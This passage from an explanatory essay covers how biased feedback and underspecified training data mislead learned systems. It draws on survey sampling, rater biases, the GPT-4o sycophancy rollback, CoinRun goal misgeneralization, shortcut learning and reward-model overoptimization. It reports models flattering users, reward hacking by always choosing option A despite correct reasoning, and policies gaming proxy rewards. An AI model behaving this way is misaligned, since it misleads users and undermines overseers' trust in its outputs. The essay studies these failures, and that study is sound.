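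Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between a person's value of the quantity and whether the sample includes them. It is zero if people are equally likely to respond whatever their value. Random sampling keeps ρ very small, around 1/√N, which is why a random sample of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one.

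Setting the squared error equal to that of a simple random sample, roughly σ²/n_eff, gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose 100,000 people respond out of 10 million, so f is 1 percent, and ρ is 0.005. Then n_eff is 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400. A slight difference in response rates can produce a correlation this small. For example, suppose half the population holds some opinion, and 1.05 percent of them respond, compared with 0.95 percent of everyone else. The survey result would then be 52.5 percent support instead of 50, an error typical of a random sample of 400 people.

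Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey. At that value, answers from 1 percent of eligible US voters, about 2.3 million people, would also be only about as accurate as 400 random ones. The formula uses the share of the population sampled, so with the same ρ, 100,000 answers from the whole US electorate would be only about as accurate as 17 random ones. Reducing the size of ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half, but calculating ρ requires some outside measure of the truth, because the sample contains only people who responded.

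In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults with the official count of first COVID-19 vaccine doses.

| Survey | Responses per week or wave | Error by mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 percentage points |
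| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 percentage points |

The Delphi-Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April, yet its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the chart. A 14-point error, like the Household Pulse's, is typical of a random sample of about a dozen people. The intervals from the small Axios-Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count also had errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5 or 10 percent.

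"Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" traces part of the Delphi-Facebook error to who responded. The survey under-represented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points and did not adjust for education. Household Pulse adjusted for both education and race but was still wrong by 14 points, so adjusting for known differences left most of its error. The big surveys also misjudged the trend, because their errors grew from a few points in January.

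The same pattern appeared in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent, compared with 14 percent for one with 2,700, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The smaller survey was still far from accurate, so a more careful design reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

### What raters have in common

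Meng's formula applies directly to feedback that users volunteer, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, if the people who click differ from those who don't. But the formula assumes that the recorded answers are right, and raters can misjudge. If they misjudge in the same direction, the error belongs in the bias term, no matter how carefully the developers choose the raters.

A preference for longer answers is a commonly reported example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies, covering different ways of collecting comparisons, in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, though, chosen answers were only about three words longer on average. Preferring a longer answer is not always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods for weakening the link between reward and length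 made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred a longer answer for good reason.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to separate such features from the rest of an answer. In a sample of existing training data, annotators comparing two answers chose the only one with a list-like structure 65.5 percent of the time, and the only one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the content roughly the same, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People and reward models mostly agreed about lists, so that preference seems to be real. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority in more than half the pairs, apparently because they had learned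 to reward something that only accompanied what the annotators liked.

The evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them is more mixed than accounts of flattering chatbots suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were. The grader matched human judgements about inappropriate agreement in about 92 percent of test cases. The paper's measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

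| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so raters in general do not simply reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, and collecting more votes in the same way would give a more precise measure of that preference. Even comparisons where the user's claim was valid might teach a reward model that agreement is good in general.

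The datasets come from different people in different roles. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users on an open website, while the judgments in HH-RLHF come from paid workers who were asked to judge answers as if they had written the requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, recruited 3,603 annotators in five countries and told them to judge by their own opinions, not by what a company might value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these differences partly explain the results, though the datasets also contain different prompts and answers.

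Experiments on personal advice show more directly how users can give high ratings to answers that don't serve them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, who either read an answer about an imagined conflict or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers rated them about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Training a model on those quality ratings would reward flattery.

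Some ratings may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, removing them would mostly have made the averages less precise. These results don't show whether the removed or the remaining annotators judged harm more accurately.

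Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias like this enters the reward even with unlimited data. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the belief against answers that correct it. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If preferences fit the reward model's formula, the fitted reward favours agreement on average exactly when

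average of log( P / (1 − P) ) > 0

The reward can favour correction even when a majority prefers agreement in most pairs, because strong rejection of a few bad answers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. Its average log-odds of winning are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.28, so the reward favours correction.

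Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, where corrections earned more reward.

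### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggests how such a preference can reach users. OpenAI writes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal it had added was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

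About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, so OpenAI had plenty of potential feedback. If users tend to approve of flattery when they click, more clicks would only have measured that approval more precisely. According to OpenAI, its pre-release trials also judge a model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A bias in users' immediate reactions could therefore affect both the reward and the test meant to catch the reward's mistakes, and a larger trial would have had the same problem.

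OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no comparison with and without the clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The episode fits the argument about shared bias but is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be.

### When errors average out

More data can make up for random labelling errors. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 60 percent of the time, but raters randomly record the opposite of what they meant in 30 percent of cases. The recorded preference for A is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent. A still wins, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the developers need about six times as many labels to be equally sure that A is preferred.

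A bias that raters share can change which answer wins. Suppose the longer answer should win 48 percent of the time, but raters' preference for length adds 5 points. It then wins 53 percent of the time, and collecting more labels makes that result look more certain. If it should win only 30 percent of the time, the same bias raises that to 35 percent and the ranking stays the same. Shared bias therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality. A policy that has already learned to avoid obvious mistakes may produce many such pairs, so a bias that was harmless early in training could change which answers win later.

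### Data with different errors

To reduce a shared bias, developers need data from a source that doesn't share it. In the example about length, a million ordinary labels had a typical error of 0.050. A thousand unbiased labels, perhaps from experts with time to check each answer, would have an error of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016. If developers simply added these to the million, the error would stay at 0.050, because the new labels would make up only a thousandth of the total. Meng concludes that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their share of the data. In this example, the best weighting gives the thousand unbiased labels about 91 percent of the weight and the million ordinary ones 9 percent, which gives an error of about 0.015.

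The careful labels are more useful if they cover some of the same comparisons as the ordinary ones. Suppose experts re-label 1,000 comparisons and disagree with the ordinary raters on 90 of them. In 70 of these, the ordinary rater chose the longer answer and the expert the shorter, and in 20 it was the reverse. The difference, 50 in 1,000, estimates the bias. If the developers subtract it from the average of all million labels, the typical error falls to about 0.009, which makes the large dataset useful again.

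Bharadwaj and colleagues applied a version of this to reward models. They added training pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature, such as padding or jargon, counted as the worse one. The reward models then contradicted the human majority on 32.5 percent of test pairs, down from 39.4 percent. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same. The new pairs could help only with biases that someone had already identified.

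Changing who gives the feedback might help too. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share any misconception in the question. Developers could test this conjecture by having both groups rate the same answers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could reveal harms that don't show up in immediate clicks.

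A different source can also have worse errors. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which could avoid raters' biases. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge's instructions also matter. They trained a small model using rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and using matching rubrics that played these values down. Training with the first set produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often. They had picked values likely to favour sycophancy. When they chose values at random, the effects went in both directions.

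## When correct labels still teach the wrong rule

A model can learn an unintended rule even when every label and reward is correct. This happens when the intended and unintended rules give the same answers throughout the training data, so nothing in the data favours the intended one.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program can generate any number of levels. In each one, the agent starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that learns to run to the right-hand end therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to collect the coin.

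In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

CoinRun doesn't quite fit the argument about misdirected systems, whose third premise is that the best-scoring outputs are not the intended ones. Collecting the coin, which is the intended behavior, does earn the best possible score. But running to the end earns the same score, so the model learned the wrong rule even though the training target was right.

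### Why a billion cases can leave a tie

Suppose a learner is choosing between the intended rule and a shortcut. To allow for noise, let each rule give its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the opposite answer 0.01. When both rules predict the correct label, each gives it a probability of 0.99, so after n such cases the likelihood ratio between them is

(0.99 / 0.99)^n = 1

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds on the intended rule by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the data. If the rules disagree on a case and its label follows the intended rule, that case multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99. The table starts from odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the shortcut.

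| Training cases | Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 agreeing | 1 | 20 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 1 billion agreeing | 1 | 20 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 1 billion agreeing, 1 disagreeing | 99 | about 5 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 1 billion agreeing, 2 disagreeing | 9,801 | about 490 to 1 for the intended rule |

Neural networks don't carry out this calculation, but their usual loss, −log p, is also the same for both rules on every case where they agree. Which rule the network learns then depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent feedback.

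Chance can also determine which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models on English sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. With some mixtures of training data, 80 runs that differed only in their random seed split into two clusters. One scored about 100 percent on sentences where the rules disagree, and the other about zero.

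Reinforcement learning can even widen an accidental lead. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), a simplified model follows several fixed rules, using rule i for a share w_i of its answers. If rules i and j both earn the highest average reward r*, and the model as a whole currently earns J, then

rate of change of log(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − J)

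Nothing in the training tasks favours rule i over rule j. But if rule i starts ahead, its lead grows for as long as the model still uses a worse rule, because J is then below r*.

### Telling the failure from a wrong reward

A training set-up is *underspecified* when many different rules fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues take the term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). *Shortcut learning* is a possible result. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

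In agents, this problem is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts capably in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. For example, it might dodge every pit in a level but head to the wrong place. If it fell into a pit because the level looked unfamiliar, that would be a failure of capability instead.

A wrong reward can produce similar behaviour, but the agent's score on its training reward distinguishes the two problems. The boat in CoastRunners scored well by circling, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves. On the original levels, though, no reward curve would show the CoinRun agent's problem.

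### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and doing it on more levels reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it.

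More levels of the original kind don't have this effect. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it on 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out, but often collected it because it lay in the agent's path.

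The exact goal an agent has learned can be hard to identify. When Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

A few examples where the right and wrong rules give different answers are not always enough to teach the right one. In a maze game, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues instead placed the cheese at varying spots in a small region around that corner, the agent did better in fully random mazes, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. A single example is enough only in the best case, and real training may need many more.

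Developers can also choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best attainable reward and what the agent earned. An agent that runs past a moved coin has high regret on that level, so this method would select such levels more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports promising results, but current versions do not prevent the failure in every case. The method also requires a level generator that can move the coin.

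### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. Every reward was correct, but the right answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

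Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, about what guessing would give. When the training options were shuffled, it got about 67 percent right. Llama 3.1-8B dropped from 82 to 31 percent, but larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same training.

Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A judging model found this kind of mismatch in about 66 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, though a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in 19 percent.

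Later training on cases where the shortcut and the correct rule gave different answers only partly fixed the problem. After 200 more updates with shuffled options, some models recovered on mathematics, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 percent of 50 questions from other subjects. The test is small and the shortcut unusually strong, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary training.

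In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that developers had introduced by accident. They found unintended behaviour in all the leading models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer.

To find causes, Murray and colleagues examined Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 training examples correctly rejected false claims in questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. These examples fitted both the rule "reject false claims" and the rule "reject claims phrased like this", and the trained model also rejected true claims in the same form, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed those examples or added correct answers about real inventors, the model rejected fewer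 true claims and still rejected more than 90 percent of false ones.

Other accidental patterns in Tülu 3 survived its later reinforcement learning and appeared in its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions. These experiments establish a cause only for Tülu 3, because the commercial models' training data is private. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, made these failures much rarer in its Claude models, so tests without system prompts probably overstate how often users see such failures.

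*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports a related shortcut, in which language models associate certain sentence structures with certain topics. It did not test models trained to reason at length, and its explanation for GPT-4o is speculative because nobody outside OpenAI could confirm what that model had trained on.

### Larger models and rare groups

A shortcut relies on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the data but is not part of the intended rule. In most real datasets the shortcut fails on some examples, so it does not fit the labels as well as the intended rule does. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models can do worse on those examples even while their average accuracy improves.

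One of their tasks was to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which few of the men are blonde. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the type of bird. They gave the rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally in training, and recorded each model's error rate on the group it classified least accurately.

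| Task | Best small model, worst-group error | Large models, worst-group error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models got every training example right, including the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that they used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions. A small model can't memorise enough exceptions, so it has to learn a rule that works for every group.

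One of their simulations shows when a model can memorise less by relying on the shortcut. It had 3,000 examples, and the shortcut failed on 300. The genuine feature was noisy, so a rule using it alone would misclassify about 16 percent of examples, or roughly 480. A model that relied on the shortcut would therefore have fewer exceptions to memorise. If the shortcut failed on half the examples, it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and relying on the genuine feature would require less memorising. In the simulations, larger models did do better on the worst group once the groups were balanced.

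Throwing data away had the same effect with the photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to a balanced subset with 3.4 percent of its images. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, lower than that of the small model trained on everything, and the two models' average errors were about the same.

Whether larger models do worse depends on the training method. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models without the extra weights, worst-group results were poor at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues also trained without them in a wide range of set-ups, and never found that larger models did worse on the worst group (*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, 2021). Larger pre-trained models consistently did better on the bird pictures. A theoretical analysis, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022),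 likewise found that size generally improves or stabilises results for rare groups. So the 2020 result shows that larger models can do worse under particular conditions, but not that this is a general rule. Tülu 3's shortcuts persisted at 405 billion parameters, which suggests that making a model larger doesn't reliably fix the problem either.

### Does pre-training supply the missing cases?

A language model is trained on a vast amount of text before it sees a developer's examples, and some of that text may already distinguish the two rules. In the Bayesian example, this would change the starting odds, so a model might choose the correct rule even if the developer's examples fit both rules equally well.

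Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide the best support for this reply in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model on ambiguous examples to classify sentences. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a".

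Models with little pre-training could recognise grammatical features when a task required them, but relied on surface patterns when both fitted the training examples. Only the model pre-trained on 30 billion words used grammar fairly regularly in such cases. For the others, Warstadt and colleagues replaced between 0.1 and 1 percent of the training examples with ones that only the grammatical rule labelled correctly. Models with more pre-training generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the grammatical rule.

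Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pre-trained models resisted shortcuts because they generalised well from a few counterexamples to the shortcut. When counterexamples were scarce, pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Pre-training may therefore make each counterexample more effective without making counterexamples unnecessary.

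In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (October 2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues tested more directly whether evidence from earlier training settles a later ambiguity. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with its subject, "keys", and not with the nearest noun, "cabinet". The researchers put sentences that reveal this kind of structure into the first stage of training and removed them from the second, which was always in English. On a test of English agreement where guessing scores 50 percent, models that never saw such sentences scored 56.0 percent, and models that saw them in English scored 61.5 percent. The gain was 1.7 points when the first stage was in German and 0.5 when it was in Japanese. These models were tiny by current standards, so the result shows that transfer from earlier training can be weak but does not establish whether it is weak in large models.

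Earlier training can also supply the wrong rule. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small model to sometimes answer questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuse those labelled "Distribution: B", and sometimes do the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions with the B label fell from 40 percent to zero.

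### When volume helps

If a fraction q of the available cases separate the two rules, a random sample of n cases has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of containing at least one of them. If q is one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a sample of 100,000 almost certainly does. More data helps here because it will probably add the missing cases. If q is zero, as in the original CoinRun, the chance is zero for a sample of any size.

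Even when q is above zero, a large model may memorise the disagreeing cases. If the simulated dataset of Sagawa and colleagues were doubled in the same proportions, it would contain 600 exceptions to the shortcut and about 960 to the genuine feature, so a model using the shortcut would still have fewer exceptions to memorise. Enough extra data might exceed the model's capacity to memorise them. Until then, changing the proportions should help more than adding data in the same proportions.

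Developers who know about a shortcut can write examples where it gives the wrong answer, and training on these may also help with shortcuts that nobody has noticed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns that mislead models that answer questions about images. Training on artificial counterexamples to some of these patterns made the models better at handling others, but lowered their overall performance.

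Some cases where the right and wrong rules disagree do not exist yet at the time of training. Barzdukas and colleagues built another artificial model whose behaviour depended on the year mentioned in a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its answers for 2025, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its answers for 2026 but did not improve those for 2027.

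## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised too far

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers produced by one policy, then scores the answers of a policy that training keeps changing. The further the policy moves from its starting point, the less its answers resemble the ones in the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how true reward changes as that distance grows.

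Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting human judgements at every stage of many runs would have cost too much. They treated its scores as the true reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against the proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

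They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the output. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of its outputs, which then has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters.

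### Two curves with a peak

With both methods, true reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in true reward over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Both depend on the method and on the proxy.

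For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). The whole gain is lost at d = α/β, twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5.

| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
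| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

In this example, ten samples give 72 percent of the best possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7 percent of it. Nobody would draw 200 billion samples, so best-of-n is a fairly safe way to use this proxy.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The slope of its gain curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the peak gain is βd. The gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

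The best-of-n formula has stronger evidence behind it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement-learning formula's predictions in a comparable way.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so true reward held up for longer. Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence for the same gain. The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning peaks at a higher true reward.

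These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy reward model ranked a sponge highest among ten answers, and that answer had a true reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it ranked a description of a tornado highest, with a much higher proxy reward but a true reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it ranked a pothole highest, with a true reward of 0.55.

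### More comparisons, more passes and a KL penalty

Proxies of every size performed close to chance until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data led to higher true reward and less overoptimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past this point, though Gao and colleagues warn that some of their other internal findings contradicted this last result.

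They also checked whether the proxies trained on small datasets had received too few updates. The table shows each proxy's loss on held-back comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

| Training | Comparisons processed | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass over 2,000 comparisons | 2,000 | 0.686 |
| Four passes over 2,000 comparisons | 8,000 | 0.684 |
| One pass over 8,000 comparisons | 8,000 | 0.655 |

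Training the proxies for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the true reward of the optimised outputs, while training them on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies were therefore limited by a lack of information rather than too few training steps. In pre-training, however, repeating text up to four times works almost as well as adding new text. Gao and colleagues chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, where new comparisons help most, so the advantage of new comparisons over repeated ones would probably be smaller for a proxy that already had 100,000 comparisons.

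Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward worked like early stopping in these experiments. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalised run earned no more of it than an unpenalised run at the same distance. The penalised run did earn more proxy reward at that distance, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

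Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with openly available models and flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Overoptimisation appeared again. With a single proxy, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent it also substantially reduced the true reward. When several proxies were combined, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough to prevent it.

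### Noise that only dilutes the gain

Noise in the proxy may not be enough to explain the fall, even though selecting for a noisy score partly selects for luck. Let V be the true reward of an answer, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy reward. Suppose V and X are independent, normally distributed, and measured from their averages, with variances σ_V² and σ_X².

To find the average V among answers with a given U, choose a number b so that V − bU is uncorrelated with U. Their covariance is σ_V² − b(σ_V² + σ_X²), so

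b = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Variables like these are independent if they are uncorrelated, so V − bU averages zero for every value of U. The average of V among answers with proxy reward u is therefore bu.

If the two variances are equal, b is 1/2 and half of any proxy gain is real. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With σ_V = 1, choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward from 1,000 would then gain 4.58 on the proxy and 2.29 in true value. A perfect proxy would have gained 3.24, so the noise reduces the attainable gain by about 29 percent.

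Because b is always above zero, true reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. Independent normal noise can make the gains smaller than expected, but cannot turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else caused the fall in their curves, and they mainly suspect that the proxies fail on answers unlike those they were trained on.

Answer length shows how that can happen. Suppose an answer of ℓ hundred words has a true reward of 6ℓ − ℓ², which is highest at 300 words, and that the training comparisons only cover answers of 100 to 200 words. Longer answers are always better in that range, so a proxy that gives 2 + 3ℓ ranks every pair correctly. At 600 words the proxy gives 20, but the true reward has fallen to 0. Adding a million more comparisons from the same range wouldn't reveal the error, but a few comparisons of answers between 400 and 500 words would, because the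 proxy ranks those pairs wrongly. These numbers are invented, but in other experiments Gao and colleagues did see optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### Rare, enormous errors

The result for normal noise also depends on extreme errors being very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Incomes and financial returns are common examples. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with no gain in true reward.

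Their construction picks a threshold t and makes the rare answers whose proxy reward exceeds t more frequent, until they make up a share a = c/t of all outputs. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about c. If the starting model produced such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly a × log(a/q), so it depends on how fast q shrinks as t grows. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with a light one, q = e^(−t).

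| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
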